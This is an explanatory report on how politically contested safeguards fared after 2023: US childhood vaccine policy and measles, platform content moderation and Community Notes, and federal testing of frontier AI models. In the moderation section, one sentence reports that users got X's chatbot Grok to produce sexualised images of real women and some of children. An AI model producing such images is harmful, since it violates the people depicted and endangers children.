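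*COVID-19 Spillover Effects onto General Vaccine Attitudes* (Lunz Trujillo et al., 2024) combined a large panel study with two other surveys. Views of the COVID-19 vaccine predicted later changes in general scepticism about vaccines, plans to get a flu shot and opinions of vaccines still in development. People on the left and those with two or more doses became more favourable, while people on the right and the unvaccinated became less so. The panel helps to show which attitude changed first, but it can't rule out a shared cause, such as a favourite broadcaster attacking all vaccines at once.

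These studies measured adults' opinions and intentions, which may not predict whether parents vaccinate a baby against measles. In Pew's 2023 survey, 88% of Americans thought the benefits of the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine outweighed the risks, about the same as before the pandemic. Republicans had turned against requiring vaccination much more than against the vaccine itself. A party can therefore become hostile to a safeguard, such as a vaccine requirement, while most of its voters continue to use the vaccine.

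### What federal officials changed after 2025

Trump's health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had spent years campaigning against vaccines and had run for president as a Democrat and then as an independent. In June 2025 he dismissed all 17 members of ACIP. Kennedy said the committee had persistent conflicts of interest and had become a rubber stamp for new vaccines, and that replacing every member would restore public confidence. His department also gave a more openly political reason, which was that the Biden administration had appointed every member and the Trump administration could not otherwise have appointed a majority until 2028.

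The conflict-of-interest argument had once been stronger. Kanter and colleagues found in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2025 that the share of ACIP members reporting a conflict had fallen from about 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued.

Kennedy's appointees soon began changing the advice. In September 2025 they voted against giving children under four a combined shot that adds chickenpox to MMR, and postponed a vote on hepatitis B, as Lee (2025) reported in *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change. Here's What to Know*. The combined shot carries a slightly higher risk of fever-related seizures than separate injections at that age, so this change had some scientific support. In December they dropped the recommendation that all newborns receive a hepatitis B shot, leaving the choice to parents and doctors when the mother tests negative.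 Supporters noted that a baby whose mother is not infected has a low risk. Paediatricians replied that tests miss some infected mothers, and that babies can also catch the virus from others at home.

On 5 January 2026 the CDC cut the number of vaccines it recommended for every child, without waiting for ACIP. Officials cited Denmark as a successful peer country that recommended fewer, and hoped a shorter list would win back trust. Techdirt, a blog highly critical of Kennedy, relayed a Danish official's reply that Denmark has universal free health care, fewer severe outcomes from these diseases and a population that trusts its government. A country with weaker medical care may have more reason to prevent a disease, because it cannot count on treating it early.

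US District Judge Brian Murphy, a Biden appointee, stopped most of this on 16 March 2026. He concluded that Kennedy had broken the law requiring balanced advisory committees and had picked "distinctly unqualified" members. The administration appealed only the part of the order about appointments (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*). Trump then turned to executive orders, signing one on 10 August that called for fewer recommended vaccines.

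| Federal action | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| New ACIP members, June 2025 onwards | Murphy's order blocks 13 of them. An appeals court heard the government's case on 6 October, and the health department is taking nominations until 31 December. |
| ACIP votes on newborn hepatitis B shots and COVID-19 vaccines | Murphy set them aside, and the government did not appeal that part. |
| Shorter childhood schedule, January 2026 | Murphy blocked it, and the government did not appeal that part either. |
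| New ACIP charter, June 2026 | It narrows the committee's role in recommending vaccines, but has little effect while the committee cannot meet. |
| Executive order, August 2026 | It directs officials to try again, through a new task force. |

The August order limited the schedule to 11 immunizations and recommended splitting MMR into three shots at separate visits, according to KTVU's *Vaccination rates for US students entering kindergarten fall as exemptions climb*. Trump cited autism, according to CBS News' *Trump signs order on childhood vaccination recommendations, citing autism*, but large studies have found no link between MMR and autism. Merck stopped selling separate measles, mumps and rubella shots in the United States in 2009, so children whose parents wait for them may go unvaccinated against all three diseases. In *The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood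 Vaccine Recommendations* (2026), KFF expected no immediate or sweeping effect, because courts had blocked similar moves and states were separating their policies from federal advice.

The lawsuit kept the older recommendations formally in place but left nobody to update them. By early October, ACIP had cancelled two meetings and had not met since the ruling. The government's lawyer, Matthew Zorn, argued that the order had left the committee without a quorum, since a judge might block any new members too. Appeals judge David Barron doubted that Judge Murphy had explained why he could block individual appointees. The medical groups' lawyer called the order an important protection for public health.

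Rochelle Walensky, who ran the CDC under Biden, listed some of the stalled work at a medical conference that autumn. It included advice on giving babies an extra early vaccine dose during measles outbreaks and updated recommendations for seasonal respiratory vaccines, which she said the CDC had not discussed since 2024. Freeman and Jacobs' account of structural deregulation fits this situation, except that a court order won by the safeguard's defenders helped cause the delay.

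The CDC's reputation has also suffered. In November 2025 the agency rewrote its website to cast doubt on its earlier statement that vaccines do not cause autism. According to IDSA Reporter, Demetre Daskalakis, who led the CDC's immunization centre until he resigned in August 2025, now advises doctors to check other sources before believing what they read on the site. Once doctors stop trusting the agency, restoring the old vaccine schedule won't be enough to restore the safeguard.

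In March 2025 the health department also cancelled more than $11 billion in pandemic-era grants, some of which paid for vaccination work. Twenty-three states and the District of Columbia sued, and in May a judge ordered the government to restore their funding, but the order did not cover states that had not sued. In August 2025 the department ended 22 projects to develop mRNA vaccines, worth almost $500 million. Kennedy said such vaccines did not protect well against respiratory infections. Many scientists replied that mRNA COVID-19 vaccines had prevented millions of deaths, and that no other method could produce a vaccine as quickly in a new pandemic.

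Under a less noticed decision, states no longer have to report how many toddlers and 13-year-olds on Medicaid are up to date with their vaccines, according to Georgetown CCF's *New CDC Data Shows Increase in Vaccine Exemptions and Less Vaccine Coverage* (2026). The decision leaves every vaccine requirement in place but makes it harder to find out where children are missing vaccines.

### States choose their own advisers

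Democratic governors responded by creating substitutes for ACIP. In September 2025, California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii launched the West Coast Health Alliance to issue joint recommendations, and a group of Northeastern states and New York City formed a similar partnership. Fifteen governors, all Democrats, announced a wider public health alliance in October.

Several states also changed their laws. California took the federal recommendations of 1 January 2025 as its baseline for insurance coverage and let its health department modify them, drawing on the AAP and other medical societies. Massachusetts made insurers cover the vaccines that its own health department recommends. About a dozen states passed laws protecting childhood vaccine recommendations in the year to July 2026, according to CIDRAP's *Over 400 state vaccine bills, 9 new laws, 2 fed charters*, which relays a count by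 The New York Times. (CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, runs a project that reviews vaccine evidence independently of the government, so it is a participant in this dispute as well as a source on it.)

Private insurers also pledged, through their trade association AHIP, to keep covering vaccines. AHIP announced in September 2025 that its members would cover every vaccine ACIP had recommended as of that month, free to patients, until the end of 2026. Insurers have a financial reason to do this because a vaccine usually costs less than a hospital stay. But the pledge was voluntary and temporary, and it applied only to AHIP's members.

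These arrangements entrench the safeguards, but with some large gaps. Federal law prevents states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most workers who get insurance through a job. States also can't license a vaccine, and they would struggle to replace the Vaccines for Children programme from their own budgets. Jason Goldman, a former president of the American College of Physicians, called the medical societies' guidance "a Band-Aid, but a necessary one" and said the societies lacked the resources to do ACIP's work for long.

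Republican-led states have moved the other way, though less far than their rhetoric suggested. In September 2025, Florida's surgeon general announced that he wanted to end all of the state's vaccine requirements. Legislators nationwide introduced more than 400 vaccine measures between August 2025 and July 2026, and 209 of them aimed to weaken vaccine rules or public trust in vaccines. Only nine became law. No state eliminated its core requirements, although Arizona and New Hampshire came close. Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma passed laws requiring children's death reports to list recent vaccinations. Observers connect these laws to a debunked claim about sudden infant death.

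This record suggests that school requirements have defenders in Republican states, or at least that many Republican legislators don't think repeal is worth the effort. West Virginia's Republican governor ordered officials in January 2025 to accept religious exemptions, but the Republican-dominated House of Delegates voted down a bill to put them into law. By August 2026, only California, Connecticut, Maine and New York still limited exemptions to medical reasons.

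Trump's August order directed the attorney general to take legal action against states without religious exemptions, according to *Trump vaccine order takes aim at states that limit exemptions* (2026), a Stateline report reposted by CLG News. A state legislative majority may not be able to protect a school vaccine requirement if the Supreme Court decides that the Constitution guarantees religious exemptions. Supporters of the exemptions see them as a matter of religious liberty, and some would defend them even for vaccines they give their own children.

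Vaccine safeguards therefore increasingly differ by state, though all 50 states still require some vaccines for school. States differ more clearly in whose recommendations they follow, which vaccines insurers must cover and how easily parents can opt out.

### Full requirements, fewer vaccinated children

The CDC's *Vaccination Coverage and Exemptions among Kindergartners* (2024, updated August 2026) reports that 92.4% of kindergartners nationwide had completed their MMR shots in the 2025–26 school year. The share exempt from at least one vaccine rose from 3.6% to 4.2% in a year. Exemption rates increased in 41 states and the District of Columbia, and were above 5% in 24 states. Because measles spreads easily, a community generally needs coverage above 95% to prevent outbreaks. Georgetown CCF found that only 11 states still reached that level.

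Coverage was 95.2% in 2019–20, and it seems to have fallen in two stages since then. It dropped to about 94% in the first full pandemic year, when non-medical exemptions were at a low of 1.9%. Missed check-ups, closed schools and unfinished paperwork are more likely causes of that decline than refusal. Coverage then fell roughly another point and a half while non-medical exemptions more than doubled to 4.0%. Medical exemptions did not increase over the period. So a little under half of the fall probably began with disruption, and most of the rest looks like parents opting out. This split is rough, because closed schools may also have failed to collect exemption forms.

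Even now, many of the children without proof of vaccination have no exemption. About 280,000 kindergartners had no record of completing the MMR series, but only about 155,000 had an exemption from any vaccine, so at least 125,000 were attending school with neither. Some had probably received the shots but lacked the paperwork, and others may have had trouble getting an appointment. For these children, enforcing the existing rule and making vaccination easier would matter more than settling the argument between the parties.

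State law visibly affects behaviour. In a 2025 study in *JAMA*, Dong and colleagues found that MMR coverage had fallen since before the pandemic in 78% of the 2,066 counties they examined. Typical county coverage rose in only four of the 33 states in the study: California, Connecticut, Maine and New York. Those are the states that allow only medical exemptions, but they are also Democratic, so the comparison alone can't separate the effect of the law from that of the voters. Mississippi helps separate the two, because its politics stayed the same when a federal court opened the way to religious exemptions in 2023. KTVZ reported that exemptions immediately jumped and MMR coverage slipped.

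Party poorly predicts some of the other state figures. Oregon, a Democratic state, had a non-medical exemption rate of nearly 10% among kindergartners in 2024–25, well above that of most Republican states. Idaho, which is heavily Republican, had a higher rate of 17% in 2025–26, up from 7% six years earlier. Suspicion of vaccines was common on parts of the left long before COVID-19. In 2019, the United States almost lost its measles elimination status after outbreaks in Orthodox Jewish communities in New York.

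Trust in medicine has also fallen across party lines. In surveys that Perlis and colleagues published in 2024, the share of adults with a lot of trust in doctors and hospitals dropped from about 72% in April 2020 to 40% in January 2024, with declines in every group they examined. Partisan conflict over the pandemic may have caused part of that loss, so it is hard to treat falling trust as an explanation fully separate from partisanship.

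Measles has returned while the school requirements remain in force. The United States had 285 confirmed cases in 2024 and 2,289 in 2025. By mid-November 2026 the CDC had counted 5,412 for the year, with more than 590 hospitalisations, according to Inquisitr's *PAHO strips US, Mexico and Bolivia of measles elimination status* (2026). States had reported 10 deaths, according to Contagion Live's *Reports Say US Loses Measles Elimination Status After 26 Years* (2026). On 17 November the Pan American Health Organization withdrew the elimination status the United States had held since 2000, after more than 12 months of continuous transmission.

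Kennedy's changes can't have caused most of this. The surge began with an outbreak in West Texas in January 2025, before he took office, in a community where many parents had refused vaccines for years. Most of the kindergartners in the latest vaccination figures were due for their first MMR shot in late 2020 or in 2021. Mexico and Bolivia lost their measles elimination status on the same day as the United States, and Canada had lost its status a year earlier, so American party politics is at most part of the explanation. Federal officials may still have weakened the response. In January 2026 Ralph Abraham, the CDC's second-in-command, called losing the status the "cost of doing business" and stressed "personal freedom", according to CIDRAP's *US measles cases soar to 588 so far this year* (2026).

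Membership of a state alliance has not protected everyone either. Pennsylvania belongs to the Northeastern partnership, but it lets parents opt out for religious or philosophical reasons, and better official advice does little for children whose parents do not follow it. By 23 November the state's measles outbreak had reached 1,638 cases and nine deaths, according to the American Hospital Association's *U.S. measles cases in 2026 now highest in 35 years* (2026).

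Parents can also change their minds about vaccination when measles is spreading nearby. MMR vaccinations rose by 55% during New Mexico's 99-case outbreak in 2025, according to CIDRAP's *As US measles cases top 1,300, report details last year's outbreak* (2026). Health officials were campaigning for vaccination at the same time, so fear of measles may not explain the whole increase. Vaccinations rose without any new school requirement, but only after people had begun to fall ill.

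## How did content moderation fare once it became partisan?

No federal law ever required Facebook to check facts or Twitter to remove hate speech, whereas every American state still requires some vaccines for school. The companies wrote most of their own moderation rules and hired the people who applied them. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) protects them from most lawsuits over removing users' posts or leaving them up. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about what to show in its main feed, so governments have little power to dictate those choices.

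Moderation is therefore the closest precedent for AI companies' safety commitments, which are also mostly company policies carried out by staff whom an owner can dismiss. Unlike a safety test on an unreleased AI model, though, moderation restricts particular people's speech, so every removed post leaves someone with a grievance.

### What the companies kept

Moderation grew quickly after the 2016 election. Facebook (now Meta) began working with outside fact-checkers that December, and YouTube banned videos promoting racial supremacy in 2019. In 2020 Meta, YouTube and Twitter adopted rules against false claims about COVID-19, and after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021 all three suspended Trump's accounts. They restored the accounts in 2022 and 2023. By then they were already loosening some of their rules.

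| Type of content | Meta | YouTube | Twitter/X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child abuse material | Rules kept | Rules kept | Rules kept |
| Terrorism | Rules kept | Rules kept | Rules kept |
| Spam and scams | Rules kept | Rules kept | Rules kept |
| Nudity | Rules kept | Rules kept | Long tolerated, formally allowed in 2024 |
| Health claims | Reduced: COVID-19 rule lifted in the US in 2023, US fact-checks ended in 2025 | Reduced: COVID-19 rules gone by the end of 2024 | COVID-19 rule dropped in November 2022 |
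| Election claims | Reduced: US fact-checks ended in 2025 | Reduced: claims of a stolen 2020 election allowed from June 2023 | Reduced: election team cut in 2023 |
| Hate speech | Reduced in January 2025 | Mostly kept, with wider exceptions | Reduced from 2022 |

The companies mostly kept the rules that seldom divide the parties and loosened those that often do. But the two groups of rules differ in other ways. Federal law requires platforms to report child abuse material they know about, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) count more than 2.6 million reports of child exploitation in the last quarter of 2025. Spam and most nudity are legal, so the law can't explain why Meta and YouTube still restrict them. But advertisers dislike both, and a reviewer can recognise a nude picture more reliably than a false claim about a vaccine. Commercial interest, ease of judgement and party politics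 mostly favoured keeping the same rules, so it is hard to say how much each mattered.

A rule that stays out of party politics can still be poorly enforced. Meta says it removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025. But citing internal documents, Reuters reported that November that Meta had projected about 10% of its 2024 revenue would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate rough and overly inclusive. X kept its ban on child abuse material, but around the start of 2026 users got its chatbot, Grok, to produce sexualised images of real women, as well as some of children.

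### A new owner, then a new president

Twitter's cuts came without a change of government. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, while Democrats held the White House and both houses of Congress, and laid off about half its staff within days. Twitter had suspended about 105,000 accounts for hateful conduct in the second half of 2021. X suspended about 2,400 in the first half of 2024, by its own count, though by then it was limiting the reach of many hateful posts instead. In the same six months, it suspended about 2.8 million accounts over child sexual exploitation.

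YouTube scaled back its moderation in steps. When it stopped removing claims that fraud had decided the 2020 election, it said the removals could restrict political speech without doing much to reduce the risk of violence. In September 2025, with Trump back in office, its parent company told the House Judiciary Committee that creators banned under its old COVID-19 and election rules would have a chance to return.

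Meta made its largest change on 7 January 2025, thirteen days before Trump's inauguration. It replaced fact-checking in the United States with notes written by users, as Associated Press' *Meta says it will follow X, replace fact-checking with community notes* (2025) reported. It also lifted several limits on what users could say about immigration and gender, including a ban on calling gay and transgender people mentally ill. Its automated systems would focus on serious offences such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud, and Meta would mostly wait for a user to complain before acting on milder ones. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, called the election a "cultural tipping point" and conceded that "we're going to catch less bad stuff". Joel Kaplan, the policy chief, estimated that one or two of every ten removals had been mistakes.

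Platformer's *How Meta's take on Community Notes misses the mark* attributes Meta's decision both to fear of retribution from Trump and to frustration with error rates. When a reporter asked Trump whether his threats had prompted the decision, he answered "Probably". The error rates were a legitimate reason to change the system, but they don't explain why Meta changed it when it did.

Meta's first results were better than many critics had feared. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States, while the share of views going to most violating content stayed about the same. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* highlighted two exceptions, violent content and bullying. Violent and graphic content has since risen further, from a little over 0.06% of views on Facebook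 before the change to about 0.20% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) attributes the latest increase to real-world events, though changes in detection also affected the figures over this period. The report puts enforcement precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one action in eleven or twelve is still a mistake, which is only a little better than Kaplan's estimate for the old system.

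Outsiders can't easily check these numbers. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* relays a much worse finding, which Meta disputes, citing its own prevalence data. In 2026 Meta also began publishing its figures twice a year instead of four times. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) presents the change as a way to match European reporting deadlines.

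### The argument over bias

Conservatives had specific grievances. In October 2020 Twitter blocked links to a New York Post article about a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son Hunter, a decision its chief executive soon called wrong. In February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that COVID-19 was man-made. It dropped the rule in May, once American officials had begun to take the possibility of a laboratory leak more seriously.

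Missouri, Louisiana and five individuals sued the federal government, arguing that Biden's officials had coerced platforms into removing lawful speech. In July 2023 a federal judge in Louisiana, Terry Doughty, barred many kinds of contact between officials and platforms. An appeals court narrowed his order, and in June 2024 the Supreme Court threw out what remained by 6 votes to 3 in *Murthy v. Missouri*. The Court held that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, partly because platforms had begun restricting similar posts before officials contacted them. It did not decide whether the officials had acted lawfully. Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, thought that the White House had probably coerced Facebook. Masnick (2026), a blogger hostile to the plaintiffs, traces the case and accuses Doughty of misquoting the evidence.

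The House Judiciary Committee, under the Republican Jim Jordan, also investigated and subpoenaed the companies' correspondence with officials. In August 2024 Zuckerberg wrote to Jordan that senior Biden officials had repeatedly pressed Meta to remove COVID-19 posts, including satire. He said the pressure was wrong but that the final decisions were Meta's. The Trump administration has made similar requests. In October 2025 the attorney general, Pam Bondi, announced that Facebook had removed a group that tracked immigration agents after her department contacted the company.

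In February 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into "tech censorship". That June it approved the merger of two advertising groups on condition that the new firm would not coordinate boycotts of publishers over their political views. Many large advertisers had left X after Musk took over, so the condition restrained one of the few groups that could financially penalize a platform for dropping its moderation rules.

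Defenders of moderation reply that unequal penalties do not prove bias. In *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users from October 2020, half of whom had shared a pro-Trump hashtag and half a pro-Biden one. By the following year, Twitter had suspended 4.4 times as many of the Trump supporters, according to Slashdot's *Social Media Sanctions Hit Conservatives More, But Due to Content Sharing*. The Trump supporters had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites.

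Reason, a libertarian magazine, expected its readers to ask who decides what counts as misinformation. To address this objection, Mosleh and colleagues also used ratings of news sites by politically balanced groups of ordinary people, and by Republicans alone, and the difference remained. They found similar patterns in other data from 16 countries between 2016 and 2023.

A neutral rule against sharing unreliable news would thus have affected more conservatives. But we can't conclude from the study that Twitter's rules were neutral, because the researchers did not know why Twitter had suspended each account. Unreliable sites may also publish true articles. After the attack on the Capitol, Twitter removed more than 70,000 accounts linked to QAnon, a pro-Trump conspiracy movement, which would have affected mostly conservatives whatever news they shared.

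Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, analysed Community Notes, X's system for attaching corrections that users of differing views find helpful. Its users flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats as misleading. So rules against misleading posts will probably look partisan in their effects even if the people applying them are impartial.

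The complaints have continued under looser rules and now also come from the left. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*, describes two from October 2026. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, accused Meta of restricting his campaign, and the electoral court ordered the company to treat both candidates equally. Meta also suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an anti-Trump protest coalition, for about 90 minutes on the afternoon of a national day of action. Meta blamed its automated systems for both problems. By June, language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests.

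### Researchers and government offices

The Stanford Internet Observatory, founded in 2019, studied online abuse and helped run a project that reported false claims about the 2020 election to platforms. Critics saw the project as a way for officials to censor speech indirectly. After subpoenas from Jordan's committee and several lawsuits, Stanford let most of the group's staff go in 2024. The university denied that it was closing the observatory, pointed out that its founding grants were running out and promised to continue its work on child safety. So even within one small institution, the less partisan work outlasted the election work. A court dismissed a suit against disinformation researchers in July 2026, but Masnick argues that the suit had already succeeded in silencing them.

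The State Department's Global Engagement Center was created in 2016 to counter foreign propaganda. Republicans objected that it had funded a British group that rated conservative American news sites as high-risk. Congress let the center's mandate expire in December 2024, while Biden was still president. The department moved some of the work to a smaller office, which Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed in April 2025.

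Election work at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) fared little better. During the 2020 campaign, CISA had forwarded state officials' reports of false election posts to the platforms, but it stopped doing so before the 2022 elections. In early 2025 the new administration put on leave staff who had worked on elections. It also stopped funding a centre that helped election offices share warnings about cyberattacks. The centre dealt mainly with hacking, so it seems to have suffered from its association with the disputed work.

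In 2025 the State Department announced that it would deny visas to people who had worked in content moderation, fact-checking or misinformation research, according to Masnick (2026), who stresses that this could exclude people who fight child abuse online. That December it barred five Europeans, including former EU commissioner Thierry Breton, saying they had pressed American platforms to censor Americans. In July 2026 a federal court in Washington ruled against the policy on moderation workers.

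### When legislators wrote the rules

Congress passed one moderation law with support from both parties. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, sponsored it, and Melania Trump campaigned for it. The Senate passed it without objection, the House approved it 409 to 2, and Trump signed it in May 2025.

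The Take It Down Act protects identifiable victims, and applying it does not require anyone to decide whether a political claim is true. That probably helped it avoid a party label. Civil liberties groups still opposed its requirement that platforms remove reported images within 48 hours, warning that people would use false complaints to remove lawful posts and that small platforms would delete first and check later. The requirement took effect in May 2026. The FTC enforces it, so its value depends partly on commissioners whom the president can now dismiss at will.

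The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) goes much further. Since August 2023, the largest platforms have had to assess and reduce risks such as threats to elections, explain their removals, hear appeals and share data with researchers. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. The act does not ban false statements in general. Enforcement has been slow. The European Commission opened its case against X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine under the act, €120 million, two years later. It fined X for selling misleading verification badges, keeping a poor archive of advertisements and obstructing researchers, not for its decisions about particular posts. American officials nevertheless denounced the fine as an attack on American companies, and the visa bans on Breton and the others followed within three weeks. In January 2026 the Commission opened another case, over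 Grok's sexualised images.

Meta has so far ended fact-checking only in the United States. Its report under the EU's disinformation code, Meta (2026), describes its European practices as under continuing review. The Buenos Aires Times (2026) reports that in September 2026 Meta announced a test of user-written notes in 16 Latin American countries, where fact-checking would continue in the meantime. European law may have encouraged Meta to keep its fact-checkers in the EU, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Meta also kept them in countries outside the EU.

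Platforms also resist laws that only require disclosure. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Social media platforms resist U.K. safety disclosures* that Meta, TikTok and X were challenging requests from Britain's regulator, Ofcom, for detailed data on their moderation.

### Do notes protect as well as fact-checkers?

Community Notes is the most serious attempt to build a safeguard that both parties can trust. Twitter launched it in January 2021, before Musk arrived, and Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since built similar systems. Volunteers write notes on posts they consider misleading and rate one another's notes. In simplified form, the algorithm predicts the rating that user *u* gives note *n* as

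rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

Here μ is the average rating, i_u is how generously the user tends to rate and i_n is how helpful the note is. The terms f_u and f_n place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which the algorithm infers from past ratings. If only one side likes a note, the product f_u × f_n accounts for its good ratings and i_n stays low. A note generally needs an i_n above 0.4 to appear publicly, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025).

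The notes that do appear are mostly good. Medical professionals who checked 205 notes about COVID-19 found 97% of them accurate. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (Borenstein et al., 2025) reviews research that found readers of different political views trust notes more than warning labels without an explanation.

*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) tracked 40,078 posts from the spring of 2023. It compared each post that received a note with a weighted average of posts that had spread in the same way until then but never received one. A note cut later reposts by 46%, but most of the sharing had usually happened before it appeared, so total reposts over a post's whole life fell by only 11.6%. Notes that arrived within about 12 hours cut total reposts by 25%, while those that took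 more than 47 hours made no measurable difference. Notes on right-leaning posts worked at least as well as those on left-leaning ones.

Delays of that length are common. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) puts the median wait for a post's first helpful note at 15.3 hours. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found that only about 10% of proposed notes were published, a share that has been falling since May 2024. Raters had rejected few of the others, and about 87% were still waiting for enough ratings from people with different views. On Meta's platforms, 6% of the first 15,000 notes had been published by September 2025, according to Engadget's *Meta tests letting anyone rate Community Notes* (2025).

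Indicator's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact checking* looked for Community Notes on posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had debunked since April 2025. It found notes on 20.5% of the X posts and 3.0% of the Instagram posts. Those without a note included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud. Meta replied that notes now appear on twice as many posts a day as its American fact-checkers used to label. Both figures can be true, because volunteers and professional fact-checkers choose different posts.

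A rough calculation suggests that notes do little to limit the spread of claims that fact-checkers have identified as false. If notes appear on 20.5% of posts making such claims and cut lifetime reposts of those they appear on by 11.6%, total reposts of posts making such claims fall by about 2.4%. With Instagram's 3.0% coverage, the fall is about 0.3%. These figures assume that posts with notes are as popular as the rest, and that the 11.6% reduction, measured on X in 2023, still holds and applies to Instagram.

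No equivalent field estimate exists for Meta's old programme. Professional fact-checkers were also slow and covered a small share of posts. In experiments that Martel and Rand published in 2024, fact-checkers' warning labels reduced people's willingness to share false headlines by about 25%, and by about 17% even among those who trusted fact-checkers least. Meta also reduced the reach of posts that fact-checkers had rated false. Neither Meta nor X does this automatically for posts with notes, according to *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025).

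Requiring agreement makes notes harder to dismiss as partisan, but it also makes them scarce on the subjects that divide the parties most. Angie Holan, who heads the main international network of fact-checkers, told Indicator she worried that polarizing claims would go "unnoted". Her members have lost money to the new system, but the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions, reached a similar view in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*. It had "serious doubts" that notes could deal with harmful misinformation, given the delays and the small number published. The board did not evaluate how notes had worked in the United States.

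Community notes also depend partly on the fact-checkers they replaced, because note writers often cite them. Meta was one of fact-checkers' two largest sources of income in 2024. After it announced the American cuts, 30% of fact-checking organisations expected to produce less and 8% thought they might close, according to *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the system in several languages.

AI has increased the number of Community Notes on X. The platform began to admit AI writers in September 2025, and a year later the number of notes published each day had risen by 86%. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that a single AI writer they built for X using versions of Grok produced 52% of the notes published in June 2026. Human volunteers still decide which notes appear, and their time is now the main constraint.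 De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) found in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* that when X let people revise AI drafts together, the shared drafts attracted too few raters and only 1.8% of the resulting notes were rated helpful, compared with 9.0% of notes written by humans and 14.1% of those written by AI alone.

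## What happened to US government testing of AI models after 2023?

Congress has never required AI companies to let the government test their models. Like content moderation, testing depends mostly on what companies agree to do, and a president can cancel the executive orders behind it in a day. Trump revoked the main order within hours of returning to office in January 2025. Seventeen months later he signed his own order, which invited companies to submit their frontier models (those among the most capable at the time) for government inspection before release.

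### Promises and reports under Biden

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. These included red-teaming, in which staff and outside experts attack a model to find dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, and sharing information about risks with one another and with governments. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, joined that September. The commitments applied to models more powerful than any then on the market, and the companies intended to keep their promises until regulation covered the same issues.

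Biden added legal duties that October with Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Companies developing the largest models had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, security measures and red-team test results, and report who held each model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Until officials set a better threshold, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

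Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second also had to report them. At that speed, a cluster would take 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 12 days, to train a model that reached the general threshold. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, so training would take longer in practice.

Biden's order required companies to report the results of relevant tests, but it gave officials no right to examine a model and no power to delay its release. Many accounts make these duties sound stricter. PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade site, describes the order as making developers test their models and share the results before release. Critics still thought the order went too far. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for securing military supplies, and opponents argued that Congress had never meant it for monitoring software companies. The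 Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but did not finish it before Biden left office.

The Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Officials got access to the models themselves through the institute. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to their major new models before and after release. The institute and its British counterpart tested one model from each company that autumn and published the results. However, the agreements did not require publication and did not cover the other frontier developers, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out.

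### Revocation and a second name

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which immediately ended the reporting duties. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which made American dominance in AI the government's policy. It required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and decide which measures conflicted with the new policy. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes this as an instruction to terminate all of Biden's measures for regulating advanced models, which is slightly stronger than the order's wording. The administration considered the old duties burdensome and argued that the United States was in a race with China that it would win by leaving developers alone.

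The revocation may be weaker evidence than it looks that political coding makes a safeguard a target, because Trump may have had no particular objection to the reporting duty. The duty put little burden on companies, since it covered only the very largest models and mostly required information that companies already had. But it was one part of a very long order that also dealt with civil rights, jobs and privacy. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal the order, partly for imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. Trump could cancel the whole order with one signature, whereas keeping the reporting duty would have meant separating it from the rest.

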